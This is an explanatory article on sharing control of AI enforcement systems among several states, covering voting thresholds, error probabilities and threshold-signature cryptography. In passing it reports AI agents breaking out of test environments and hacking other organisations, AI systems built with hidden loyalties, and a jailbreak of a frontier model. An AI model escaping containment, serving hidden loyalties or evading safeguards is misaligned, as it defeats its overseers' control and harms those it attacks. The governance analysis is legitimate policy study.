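# Multi-party control over AI enforcement systems

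## What an AI enforcement system does and why its control might be divided

An AI enforcement system monitors AI development for breaches of an agreed limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model, and can act on the breaches it finds. It might pause a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model), switch off chips or send inspectors to a data centre. The system includes the monitoring equipment, the people or bodies who decide what to do, and the means of acting. Nobody has yet built a complete system, though researchers have designed many of the parts.

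Anyone with sole control of an AI enforcement system could use it against rivals who had broken no rule. Many proposals therefore divide control among several people, organisations or states. However, the party that the others need to stop may then hold one of the votes.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an international AI agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms for checking and compelling compliance. They compare the mechanisms in eight proposals and find that most are slight variants of one another. Seven of the eight proposals call for on-site inspectors, six for challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) and four for kill switches. They do not study the institution, but control of the system depends largely on it, because it determines who may send inspectors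 or activate kill switches and who can block those actions.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose five states, A to E, have agreed on a cap and jointly run a monitor, the part of the system that watches AI development and reports suspected breaches. The monitor is often itself an AI system. This one tracks power use and network traffic at large data centres. It flags a site in E where the readings look like a training run well above the cap, which would finish in 30 days at its present pace. E's government replies that the site is only answering users' requests with models it already has.

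The flag is the first of four steps, and the five states can already divide control here. Each could keep its own instruments at the site, or all five could have to agree before anyone changes the monitor's software. If A alone maintains the monitor, A's engineers can fabricate an alarm or delete one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) rates the readiness of AI monitors, which it calls "automated auditors", as low, meaning that they lack even a working prototype. It gives its highest rating to controls at the data centre itself, a group that includes kill switches for chips. These ratings are seventeen months old, which is a long time in this field.

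Next, analysts judge the evidence by comparing the readings with E's explanation, and they may ask E to rerun a declared computation while inspectors watch. The analysts could work for one state's agency or sit on a panel from several states. The states could also keep the analysts separate from the people who give orders, so that a government with something to gain from stopping E does not rule on whether E has cheated.

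Then someone orders a pause, and finally it is carried out. Either an operator cuts the power, or the chips stop because their operating licences (signed permissions that expire) have run out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gathering chips into monitored facilities lets an operator cut the power to a whole site from a single point. That makes a shutdown dependable, but it also gives one operator sole control over it unless the states require a second operator or chips that check for several signatures.

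Each of the four steps depends on the one before it, so a party that controls any one of them can prevent enforcement. It can silence the monitor, call the evidence weak, withhold its approval or leave the power on. Controlling an early step is less useful to a party that wants to enforce without cause, because the people responsible for later steps can still refuse. Controlling the last step is much more useful, because requiring a vote of the five states does not restrain A if its technicians can cut the power without one.

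Most proposals divide control over the order. The five governments are controllers, meaning that each one's approval counts towards a decision to enforce. The threshold is the number of approvals a decision needs. If it is three of the five (written 3-of-5), A, B and C can order the pause over E's objection. If it is 5-of-5, every state is a veto player, a controller that can block a decision alone, and E is unlikely to vote to stop itself. Under 4-of-5, no state has a veto, but E and one other state can form a blocking coalition, a group large enough to stop a decision by withholding approval.

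Suppose three of the five controllers must agree to a decision. A and B vote to stop the run, C wants more evidence, and D does not answer. The outcome depends on the default, which is what happens if the controllers reach no decision. If the run continues until they stop it, E only needs the decision to be delayed for thirty days. If the chips need a new licence every week, the run stops unless E finds enough votes to renew the licence.

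On day ten, the controllers have to decide whether to pause the run without knowing whether E's government is telling the truth. If it is, a pause would be a wrongful action, meaning enforcement against someone who has not broken the rules. If the government is lying and the run finishes, the result is a missed action, meaning a failure to enforce against a real breach.

### The fear of a single controller

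Suppose instead that A runs all four steps. A's officials can see who is training what at every large data centre in the five states, and can stop any of it. They could misuse this power even without bad intentions. A's companies compete with E's, so the officials will tend to treat a doubtful reading from a competitor's site as stronger evidence of a violation than it is.

Until recently, a government that wanted to abuse a power like this needed a large staff. Leaders who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse, stall or talk to a newspaper. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that this may change because AI systems that do the work themselves remove the need for those people's consent. The paper describes leaders who replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, developers who build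 in hidden loyalties, and small groups that keep the most capable systems to themselves.

The argument applies fairly directly to enforcement. Monitoring the world's large data centres by hand would take thousands of analysts, and many people would handle an order to fabricate a breach at a rival's site. If an AI did the monitoring, only two or three people might handle that order.

For this to happen, AI systems must be good enough to replace the analysts, which is now plausible for sifting logs and measurements, and they must obey improper orders as readily as proper ones. Developers could train a monitor to refuse improper orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, along with audits for hidden loyalties and access for several independent parties. But a sole controller who can retrain the monitor can also train it to stop refusing. Dividing control restores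 some of the resistance to improper orders that the staff used to provide. It is a weak substitute, because five governments offer fewer chances for someone to object than a thousand employees do, and each government has its own interests.

Barnett and colleagues face the same difficulty. They list extreme concentration of power among the dangers that a halt to AI development should avert, but grant that the system needed for a halt would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". They argue that narrow oversight now would spare the world far more invasive measures later. That may well be right, but it only supports having a system and doesn't settle who should control it.

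### The fear of a system that never acts

If the states take ten days to confirm the alarm, ten to judge the evidence and ten to vote, E will finish its thirty-day run before anyone acts to stop it. A government that sympathises with E, or sells it chips, can also delay action without defending the breach by asking for one more test. As long as the evidence is inconclusive, the request will sound reasonable.

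A wrongful pause is also easier for the controllers to repair than a missed action. After a wrongful pause, E's engineers restart from their last saved copy, having lost time and money. After a missed action, E can copy the finished model to places no inspector knows about, and switching off the original site then achieves little. If the model is dangerous, this is a strong reason to make stopping easy. But a state will hesitate to join an agreement that lets any three of its rivals halt its industry, so E may not join without some power to refuse.

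### One government acts: the order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, called it the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order applied to finished models and did not pause any training run, but it is otherwise a fair example of enforcement by a single controller.

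Researchers at Amazon reportedly raised the alarm after finding a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, according to *What does global governance of AI look like?*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The matter reached the White House, the administration weighed the evidence, and Commerce gave the order by letter. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes such letters as an existing tool that the government does not make public, and this use as unprecedented in breadth. Anthropic carried out the order by switching both models off for everyone, because it could not verify its users' nationality at scale, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were off by the end of the night. A committee of five states would very likely have taken longer.

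It is unclear whether the directive was wrongful. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but if it describes the letter correctly, outsiders had little from the government to compare with its account. It is also unclear what rule Anthropic could have broken. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of new models, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

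The Trump administration also had an older dispute with Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court in June. Revenge is unproven as a motive for the order, but it is hard to rule out because the same administration judged the evidence and gave the order.

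About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could regain access to Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press reported. The Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the episode had turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

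### Many signers and no power to stop anyone

By contrast, both governments and companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and notes that the Call remains open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

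The signers of the Paris Call agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training, but no signer gains the right to make another use its switch. In the five-state example, E would have promised to install an off switch but kept control of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signers set no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is more useful for the first two steps of enforcement, because the signers also promise common evaluation methods and quicker alerts about serious incidents, both of which a future body would need.

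The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, is the closest thing to a multi-state body with power over AI developers. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 93 therefore covers models on the market and has no express provision for halting a training run.

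The first test of EU AI enforcement is moving slowly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. It can fine them up to 3% of yearly sales, although the Act's research exemption may cover the incidents. Legal procedure probably explains the pace better than the number of member states does, but a run like E's would have finished several times in that period.

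The United Nations is at an earlier stage. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he described two UN bodies to the Security Council, a Global Dialogue that gives every country a voice and a Scientific Panel that gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI have gone further and proposed an international body with authority to slow the most advanced development "when needed". As of early December 2026, that body is still a proposal, and no group of states has an express power to order a developer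 to stop a training run.

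## How many approvals to require

Before giving a joint body the power to pause training runs, the five states in the earlier example would have to choose how many approvals a pause requires. If they required fewer, they would stop more real breaches but also pause more innocent sites. Basic probability shows how large these effects are. The simplest calculation assumes that the controllers are honest and judge the evidence independently. That assumption is too generous to most governments, but it gives a baseline.

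### The k-of-n formula

Let each of n controllers approve a pause with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that A, B and C approve while D and E refuse is p³(1 − p)². There are ten ways to pick three states out of five, so the chance of exactly three approvals is 10p³(1 − p)². A 3-of-5 rule also allows a pause when four or five states approve, so those chances go into the total as well. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i controllers from n, the general formula is:

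P(pause) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

The value of p depends on whether the site has broken the cap. Suppose a controller approves with probability 0.9 if the breach is real and 0.1 if the monitor has flagged a site that kept to the cap (a false alarm). These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured how well governments judge this kind of evidence. For a real breach under 3-of-5, the three terms are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, which add up to 0.991.

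| Approvals needed | Chance of a pause: real breach | Chance of a pause: false alarm | Chance of a pause: real breach, E always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.410 | 0.9999 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.081 | 0.996 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0086 | 0.948 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.0005 | 0.656 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.00001 | 0 |

A single controller with these abilities would pause on one in ten false alarms and miss one in ten real breaches. Under 3-of-5, the group gets fewer than one in a hundred of each wrong, so dividing control can improve decisions as well as restrain whoever makes them. Much of that benefit is lost at the extreme thresholds. If one approval is enough, 41% of false alarms end in a pause, because any of the five can make the mistake. If all five must approve, the states miss 41% of real breaches.

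Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use the same formula to find the best threshold for a committee that accepts or rejects projects. Here the "project" is a pause. The best threshold depends on β, which they define as the harm of a wrongful pause divided by the benefit of a justified one, multiplied by the number of false alarms for each real breach. With the probabilities above, each approval multiplies the odds that the breach is real by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. Three approvals and two refusals therefore multiply the odds by nine overall, and 3-of-5 is the best rule when β is between 1/9 and 9. The best rule is 4-of-5 when β is between 9 and 729, and unanimity only when β is above 729.

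Suppose 50 of 1,000 alarms are real. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the states would order about eight wrongful pauses and miss fewer than one breach. Under 4-of-5, they would probably order no wrongful pauses but miss four breaches. 4-of-5 is better if both errors are equally bad, but 3-of-5 is much better if a missed breach is ten times worse. Frequent false alarms are therefore a reason to require more approvals, and improving the monitor would let the states require fewer.

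### A controller who always refuses

The last column of the table drops the assumption that E is honest. E's government never votes to stop its own run, so all approvals must come from the other four. Under 3-of-5, the chance of stopping a real breach falls from 0.991 to 0.948, which is a tolerable loss. The chance falls to 0.656 under 4-of-5, because A, B, C and D must all recognise the breach, and to zero under 5-of-5. If D sells chips to E and also refuses, the chance is only 0.729 even under 3-of-5, and zero under 4-of-5.

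A hostile rival has the opposite effect. If A votes to pause E's sites whatever the evidence, only two of the other four need to make a mistake, and the chance of wrongful action under 3-of-5 rises from 0.0086 to 0.052. If A always approves and E always refuses, the decision depends on B, C and D, and any two of them can approve a pause. The group would then pause E's sites in 97% of real breaches and 2.8% of false alarms, which is worse than five honest controllers would do but better than one would.

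E's refusal also changes which threshold is best. With four honest voters left, 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 do equally well when β is 1, and 2-of-5 does better when β is lower. Since a wrongful pause is easier to repair than a missed breach, β could well be below 1 unless false alarms greatly outnumber real breaches. This is a fair argument for a low threshold, but it rests on the assumption that every wrongful vote is an honest mistake.

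### How many can abuse the system and how many can block it

Controllers who act together on purpose do not make random errors, so the probabilities above no longer apply. It is simpler to count them. Any k controllers can order a pause, justified or not. Any n − k + 1 can prevent one, because only k − 1 others remain, which is one too few. The two numbers always add up to n + 1:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

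When five states control the system, the number needed to abuse it and the number needed to block it add up to six. Raising the threshold by one therefore means that abuse takes one more state and blocking takes one fewer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three states can abuse the system and three can block it. Under 4-of-5, abuse takes four states but blocking takes only two, and under 5-of-5 a single state can block.

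Raising both numbers requires adding controllers. For the system to withstand any f bad controllers, whether they want to abuse it or block it, both k and n − k + 1 must be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 2f + 1. A 3-of-5 rule withstands two bad controllers and a 4-of-7 rule withstands three. If votes are weighted, the same formula applies to votes instead of controllers. Key-holders who cheat with their part of a split key cause further problems. New controllers help only if they decide independently. If two states join a group of five and always vote with A, then A needs only one more vote to reach 4 of 7, where it used to need two more to reach 3 of 5.

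With a threshold of half or less, opposing groups can repeatedly reverse each other's decisions. Under 2-of-5, A and B could order a pause, D and E could lift it, and A and B could order it again. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) discusses this objection and points to the US Supreme Court as a counterexample. Four of the nine justices can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot undo that choice. The five states could likewise let two of them start a pause and require three to end it early.

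### When the controllers rely on the same evidence

The formula assumes that controllers make mistakes independently. That is unlikely if all five read the same report from the same monitor.

Suppose the monitor reviews each alarm after E has replied, and its verdict is wrong in 10% of false alarms. In half of all cases, all five controllers copy the verdict. In the other half, they judge for themselves, as before. Each controller is still as accurate as in the table and approves 10% of false alarms. But under 3-of-5, the chance of wrongful action rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.0086, or about 0.054, more than six times the earlier figure.

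A higher threshold hardly helps. Under 5-of-5 the chance is still 0.050, because whenever the controllers copy a wrong verdict, all five of them copy it. Even a hundred controllers would not lower it. Unanimity would still miss about a quarter of real breaches while adding little protection. To get below 0.050, the states would need a more accurate monitor, a second one built by other people, or controllers who copy less often.

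Each controller's record looks fine on its own, so to find the problem an auditor would have to check how often the controllers are wrong in the same cases. People also tend to defer to automated systems, and even controllers who don't defer may copy each other to save money. *A Capture Theory of Committees* models a committee whose members can each pay to investigate a project, and finds that only one does while the rest avoid the expense. The uninformed members are still useful in that model, because anyone who wants to buy the decision must bribe them too. So five governments that all rely on A's intelligence service may be harder to bribe than A alone, though they are no better at spotting A's mistakes.

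### How long the approvals take

Requiring more approvals also slows decisions. Assume that each willing controller answers independently, after one day on average, and that its chance of answering in the next hour stays the same however long it has already taken (an exponential response time). With five answers outstanding, the first arrives after an average of 1/5 of a day. Four are then outstanding, so the next takes another 1/4 of a day, and the one after that takes 1/3. Three approvals therefore take an average of 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.78 days. The last two add 1/2 a day and 1 day, so all five take 2.28 days.

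Nearly half of the time needed for unanimity is spent waiting for the slowest state. This would matter little if governments answered within a day. If they take ten days on average, three approvals take an average of 7.8 days and all five take 22.8. E's run had 20 days left when the controllers took up the case on day ten. The chance of getting approvals in time is 98% for three and 48% for all five, even though the calculation assumes that every state wants to approve. If E never answers, getting three approvals from the other four states takes 10.8 days on average, and getting all four takes 20.8, which is longer than the run had left.

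These figures assume that everyone receives the request at once. If it goes from one capital to the next, five approvals take 50 days. The figures also assume that no state stalls deliberately. A state that wants the run to finish will answer on day 31, and the other parties can't predict that from its average response time in earlier cases.

### The cost of reaching agreement

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) analyze the trade-off between the two kinds of harm in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They ask which voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what the group will vote on. External costs are what others impose on you through decisions you opposed. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because you can then veto any decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting agreement, and these rise with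 the threshold. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. Simple majority has no special status in this theory, and different kinds of decision deserve different rules. The more closely a decision resembles confiscating property, the higher the threshold people should want.

Unlike a request for E's power records, an extended pause comes fairly close to confiscation, because it stops E from using chips it has paid for. The five states might therefore require two approvals to demand records, three to order a short pause and four to order a long one.

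Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because each voter's consent becomes indispensable. Under 5-of-5, D could hold out until the others dropped a tariff. Under 3-of-5, A could turn to C instead, so D would gain little by holding out. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, explains that getting any three people in a larger group to agree is much easier than getting everyone in a group of three to agree, because a refuser can be replaced. The same holds for the honest controllers in the table. A 3-of-3 rule stops 73% of real breaches and takes 1.83 days, while 3-of-5 stops 99% and takes 0.78 days. However, adding the two controllers also raises the chance of wrongful action from 0.001 to 0.0086.

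Dougherty and colleagues tested the argument by simulating votes among 100 people in three groups: one that tended to lose from a proposal, one that tended to gain, and one that tended to do neither. A typical voter's expected loss stayed roughly level for thresholds up to 45, dropped sharply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above that. Unanimity does protect people, as Buchanan and Tullock argued, but in a large group a threshold of 60 protects them about as well and is far easier to reach. The table shows the same pattern for five controllers, though the drop is less sudden. Requiring a fourth approval prevents about eight wrongful pauses per thousand false alarms, and requiring a fifth prevents fewer than 0.5 more.

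Dougherty and colleagues also found cases that the original theory does not account for. If one group consistently misjudges its own interests, high thresholds can block proposals that would benefit everyone. When a series of proposals favours some groups at the expense of others, a middling threshold can hurt the losers more than a low one, because a proposal passes only later in the series, when the proposals have become more harmful to them.

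Evidence from real organisations is consistent with at least the argument about decision costs. Sommerer and colleagues (2021) found that international organisations make more decisions when they use majority voting, though this may partly be because states that already agree are more willing to accept majority votes. Counting decisions also doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

### Chains of approval and veto players

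Sah and Stiglitz compare committees with two other arrangements, which they call hierarchies and polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a project goes from one level to the next, and any level can reject it. In a polyarchy, it goes from one unit to another until one accepts it. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires one approval, but both usually need fewer reviews. With five reviewers and the probabilities used above, a committee always needs five reviews. A hierarchy needs an average of 1.1 for a false alarm, because the first level rejects most of them, and about four for a real breach. However, Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy has the longest delays of the three arrangements and a committee has the shortest.

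This matters even if the states vote as a committee, because each of the four steps of enforcement, from the alarm to the shutdown, depends on the one before it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the system stops only 66% of real breaches. Replacing the third step, the order to pause, with a 3-of-5 vote raises this to 72%, and a perfect vote would raise it only to 73%. Once the threshold is sensible, the states would gain more from adding a second monitor or a second way to cut the power than from changing the voting rule further.

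Political scientists study the same problem by asking who can block a change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that the status quo becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. However, an extra veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the others, because it will accept any change they all accept. Tsebelis treats this extra veto as "absorbed".

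If D and E both have vetoes and D objects whenever E does, taking away E's veto would achieve nothing, yet the five states could spend months negotiating over it. Before bargaining over the number of vetoes, they should ask whose interests differ. Tsebelis is also neutral about whether change is good, since that depends on what you think of the status quo. While E's run is under way, the status quo is that it continues, so vetoes protect E, though they could work against it under licences that expire.

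One of his examples is the European Union. Its governments had long decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, although the rules already permitted qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but gives no single state a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, brought qualified majorities into use. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This fits the theory well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because governments that gave up their vetoes to build a single market presumably wanted one.

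Tsebelis adds that when a political system cannot produce change, judges or officials may step in and make the rules themselves. Similarly, if an enforcement vote is deadlocked and A believes that E is about to finish a dangerous model, A may act alone, with export controls or something worse. The voting rule would then have led to one state controlling enforcement, which it was meant to prevent.

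### Why unanimity can punish the innocent

Under the formula, requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful action. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show in *Convicting the Innocent* that this result can fail when jurors vote strategically, even if they all want the right verdict. Juries that must be unanimous may then convict more innocent defendants than juries that need fewer votes, and the risk can grow with jury size.

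The reason is that a vote matters only when it changes the result. Say that C's own evidence suggests E is innocent. Under 5-of-5, C's vote matters only if the other four all approve. If they are voting on their evidence, their approvals outweigh C's doubt by 729 to 1 with the probabilities in the table, so C should approve despite its own evidence. But the other four can reason the same way, and if everyone ignored their doubts, the approvals would mean nothing. In the stable outcome, each controller sometimes votes against its own evidence.

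The effect is large with five controllers. If false alarms are as common as real breaches and both errors are equally bad, a controller under a 5-of-5 rule whose evidence points to innocence still approves about half the time. The chance of wrongful action is then 0.050, compared with 0.00001 in the table, and the chance of stopping a real breach is 0.773. Requiring nine controllers to agree unanimously raises the chance of wrongful action to 0.065. A 3-of-5 rule leads to fewer wrongful actions than 5-of-5 and stops more real breaches. It also gives controllers no reason to vote against their evidence, because a vote changes the outcome only when the other four are split evenly.

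A 4-of-5 rule can have the same weakness. When everyone knows that E will refuse, the other four must all approve. If they vote strategically, the probability of wrongful action rises from 0.0001 to 0.042.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) disputes the conclusion because real juries talk before they vote and can end in a mistrial. If the model includes either feature, honest voting can be stable, and unanimity then beats every other rule. This seems a good answer for a panel of analysts who share a goal and can compare their readings. It is weaker for the vote on the pause, because E would use the discussion to mislead the others, and a mistrial while the computers are running gives E more time. Strategic approval also takes careful reasoning about what other voters know, and officials may just vote on the evidence they see. The disputed result is better as evidence that unanimity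 is an unreliable safeguard than as a forecast of how often governments would get a case wrong.

### When the controllers are states

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members share an objective and judge differently only because they have different information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors likewise all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. States' objectives differ because each has its own allies, debts and industries. E may already know that the breach is real, in which case a better briefing won't change its vote. A state's p will also vary with the target. A might approve 95% of well-founded pauses against E but 20% against its own ally, and an average over past cases would hide this difference.

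Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires voters to be unsure which side they will be on, since only then will they choose a rule that is fair to everybody. They say the theory fails where voters can foresee permanent coalitions. For AI enforcement, the sides are easy to foresee. A state with no large data centre knows that nobody will pause its training runs, so a wrongful pause would do it little harm and it can accept a low threshold. A state with the largest data centres will want a high one. States would therefore negotiate the threshold already knowing who their opponents are.

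All the calculations also assume that a pause happens once enough controllers approve it. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models votes among sovereign states, which nobody can force to obey the result. In the model, a government that loses a vote complies only if the future benefits of cooperation exceed what it would gain by defecting now. When governments care enough about the future, the best rule is usually some form of majority. When they don't, the losing governments ignore majority decisions, and unanimity is the best rule that can last. Majority rule is easier to sustain among states that usually agree and in organisations that decide often. When governments care moderately about the future, the best rule in the model is unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority voting for minor ones.

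This is a problem for a 3-of-5 vote to stop E. The stakes of a frontier training run are about as high as stakes get, the states would rarely vote on one, and E could gain a great deal from defecting once. However, the model assumes that collective action works only if every member takes part, which need not be true of a pause. If the other states can stop the chips remotely, they can do so without E's cooperation at the time, but they still need E to agree to install the controls beforehand and to leave them in place afterwards. Physical enforcement therefore makes majority voting more credible, but it can't entirely replace consent.

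States may not use the threshold written in the treaty. Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules but that many often decide by consensus instead. *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016) coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with Maggi and Morelli's claim that organisations tend to move from unanimity to majority and never back, though a switch to consensus may leave the formal voting rule in place.

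Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, judge all the major systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, and less to the great powers. For E's run, a habit of consensus would do more damage than a badly chosen threshold. If the treaty requires three of five approvals but the states never vote until everyone is ready to agree, E can block a pause by refusing.

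## Splitting a key so that no one can act alone

If A's technicians can stop the chips by themselves, they can ignore any vote of the five states. The states could prevent this by building the threshold into the chips, so that a chip accepts a command only if at least three of the five states took part in making it.

The chips would use digital signatures to verify orders. A signer keeps a private key, which is a very large secret number, and publishes a public key calculated from it. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for an order, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the order. If someone changes even one letter of the order, the check fails. If every chip stores the public key and ignores orders without a valid signature, whoever has the private key controls the chips, so dividing control among several parties means dividing the private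 key among them.

Cutting the key into pieces is a poor way to share control of it. If A, B and C each hold four digits of a twelve-digit key, A and B can guess C's four digits in at most 10,000 tries. And if C loses its piece, A and B can recover the key only if guessing the missing digits is feasible.

### Shamir's scheme by hand

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, but many parabolas pass through any two points. To let any three people recover a secret, a dealer (whoever creates the shares) encodes the secret in a parabola and gives each person one point on it.

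The arithmetic is modular, which means that numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Modulo 17, only the numbers 0 to 16 exist, so 19 becomes 2 and −2 becomes 15. Suppose that the secret is 5. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

The secret is f(0). A's share is f(1), B's is f(2), and so on:

- A: f(1) = 10
- B: f(2) = 19, which becomes 2
- C: f(3) = 32, which becomes 15
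- D: f(4) = 49, which becomes 15
- E: f(5) = 70, which becomes 2

Any three holders can work back to f(0) by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. A holder's weight depends only on which three take part. For each of the other two holders, divide that holder's x by the difference between that x and your own, then multiply the two answers. With A, B and C, A's weight is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. B's is −3 and C's is 1, so:

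3(10) − 3(2) + 1(15) = 39, which is 5 modulo 17

C, D and E get the same answer with different weights, 10, −15 and 6, because 10(15) − 15(15) + 6(2) = −63, which is 5 modulo 17. For a threshold of k, the dealer uses a polynomial whose highest power is k − 1.

Suppose that A and B try to find the secret without anyone else. They know that it equals 3(10) − 3(2), or 24, plus C's share. But C's share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If it is 10, the secret is 0. If it is 16, the secret is 6. Because the dealer chose the 3 and the 2 at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely. A and B's shares contain no information about the secret, so a faster computer would not help them. They could still guess it by trying all 17 possibilities, so real systems use far larger numbers, typically with more than 70 digits.

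The scheme has two weaknesses. If C reports 14 instead of 15, the sum comes to 4, and A and B can't tell from the arithmetic that anything is wrong. More seriously, whoever adds up the shares learns the key and can sign alone from then on, so the five states would lose joint control the first time they used the key.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove the second weakness because the holders combine partial signatures without ever combining the shares themselves. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify one such method, called FROST (short for "Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold"), in *RFC 9591*, a public technical document with enough detail for programmers to build it.

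FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which have a simple form. A single signer with private key s picks a one-time random number r and calculates:

z = r + c × s

Here c is a number that anyone can compute from the order, the public key and a public value derived from r. The signature consists of z and that public value. Since the formula contains only one multiplication by s and one addition, several holders can each calculate a part of it.

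Take the shares from before, and let c be 4. A, B and C pick the one-time numbers 6, 9 and 11. Each multiplies its share by its weight and by 4, then adds its one-time number:

- A: 6 + 4 × 3 × 10 = 126, which becomes 7
- B: 9 + 4 × (−3) × 2 = −15, which becomes 2
- C: 11 + 4 × 1 × 15 = 71, which becomes 3

The parts add up to 12. A single signer with the whole key would have used r = 6 + 9 + 11 = 26, which becomes 9, and got 9 + 4 × 5 = 29, which becomes 12 as well. The three have produced the signature for the key 5 without anyone calculating 5. A's part doesn't reveal A's share because the 6 masks it. But if A ever used the 6 again for another order, anyone who saw both parts could subtract one from the other and work out A's share.

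FROST is more elaborate than this. Each holder picks two one-time numbers and mixes them in a proportion that depends on the order being signed and the list of signers, which blocks a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. In the first round of signing, the holders publish commitments to their one-time numbers. In the second, each receives the order and returns its part of the signature. A coordinator chooses the signers, passes the messages and adds up the parts.

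The coordinator can't forge anything, even with the help of k − 1 holders. But it can refuse to start a run or pretend to lose a message, so if A's computers do the coordinating, A has a veto that isn't in the treaty. Connolly and colleagues describe a version in which the holders send everything to one another and need no coordinator. The extra messages seem a minor drawback for an enforcement system.

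A holder can also sabotage a run. Once the coordinator has picked A, B and E, all three must finish, so the run fails if E sends a wrong number or goes silent. If the number is wrong, the others can check each part separately, find that E's is bad and start again with C. Silence is harder to deal with because FROST leaves users to decide how long to wait. Still, each failed run exposes at least one saboteur, so two saboteurs can spoil at most two runs before A, B and C sign without them. A separate protocol called ROAST automates these retries.

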